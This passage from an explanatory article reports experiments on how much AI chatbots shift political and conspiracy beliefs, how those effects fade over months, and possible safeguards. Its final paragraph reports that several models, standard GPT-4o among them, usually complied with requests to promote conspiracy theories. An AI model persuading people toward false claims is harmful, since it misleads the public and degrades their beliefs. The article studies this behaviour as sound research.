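Persuasion doesn't require a conversation, however. Some participants instead read a single 200-word message, which moved opinions by 6.1 points if GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points if GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with these models were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively. It is much easier to get people to see a short message than to have a conversation, although these readers were also paid for their attention.

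The effects also shrank with time. A month after Study 1, the team asked participants for their opinions again:

| | Immediate effect (points) | After one month (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first conversation | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| GPT-4o, second conversation | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| GPT-4o, single message | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

An effect of 3 or 4 points after a month is not trivial, especially since a debrief had told participants that an AI had tried to persuade them. But the first conversation had lost almost all its advantage over the single message. In their later study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted participants after 5 to 10 months, and the AI persuaders' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation seems unlikely to change someone's politics for long. Regular use of a chatbot that always argues for one side might do more,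 but none of these experiments tested that.

People may also be less willing to repeat a false claim than to believe it. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts before and after the conversation. The share of people willing to post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points when the chatbots argued against it. The share rose by at most about 9 points when the chatbots argued for the theory, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

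### Possible safeguards

Instructing the model to be accurate is the simplest remedy, and it suits a campaign that doesn't want to mislead anyone. Nobody has tested this instruction together with the AISI information prompt. But GPT-4o was about as effective at arguing against conspiracy theories with an accuracy instruction as without one, so accuracy may reduce persuasion only a little when there are plenty of true facts to use. The instruction would do less to prevent one-sided arguments, and someone who wants to deceive can leave it out.

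Developers could build the same restraint into their models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that if audiences can't spot inaccurate claims, accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the systems. GPT-5.2 shows that a strong model can refuse to promote conspiracy theories. But standard GPT-4o tried to promote them in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the version with its safeguards removed, and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also usually complied. One developer's safeguards also can't stop a propagandist from using another company's model or an open one.
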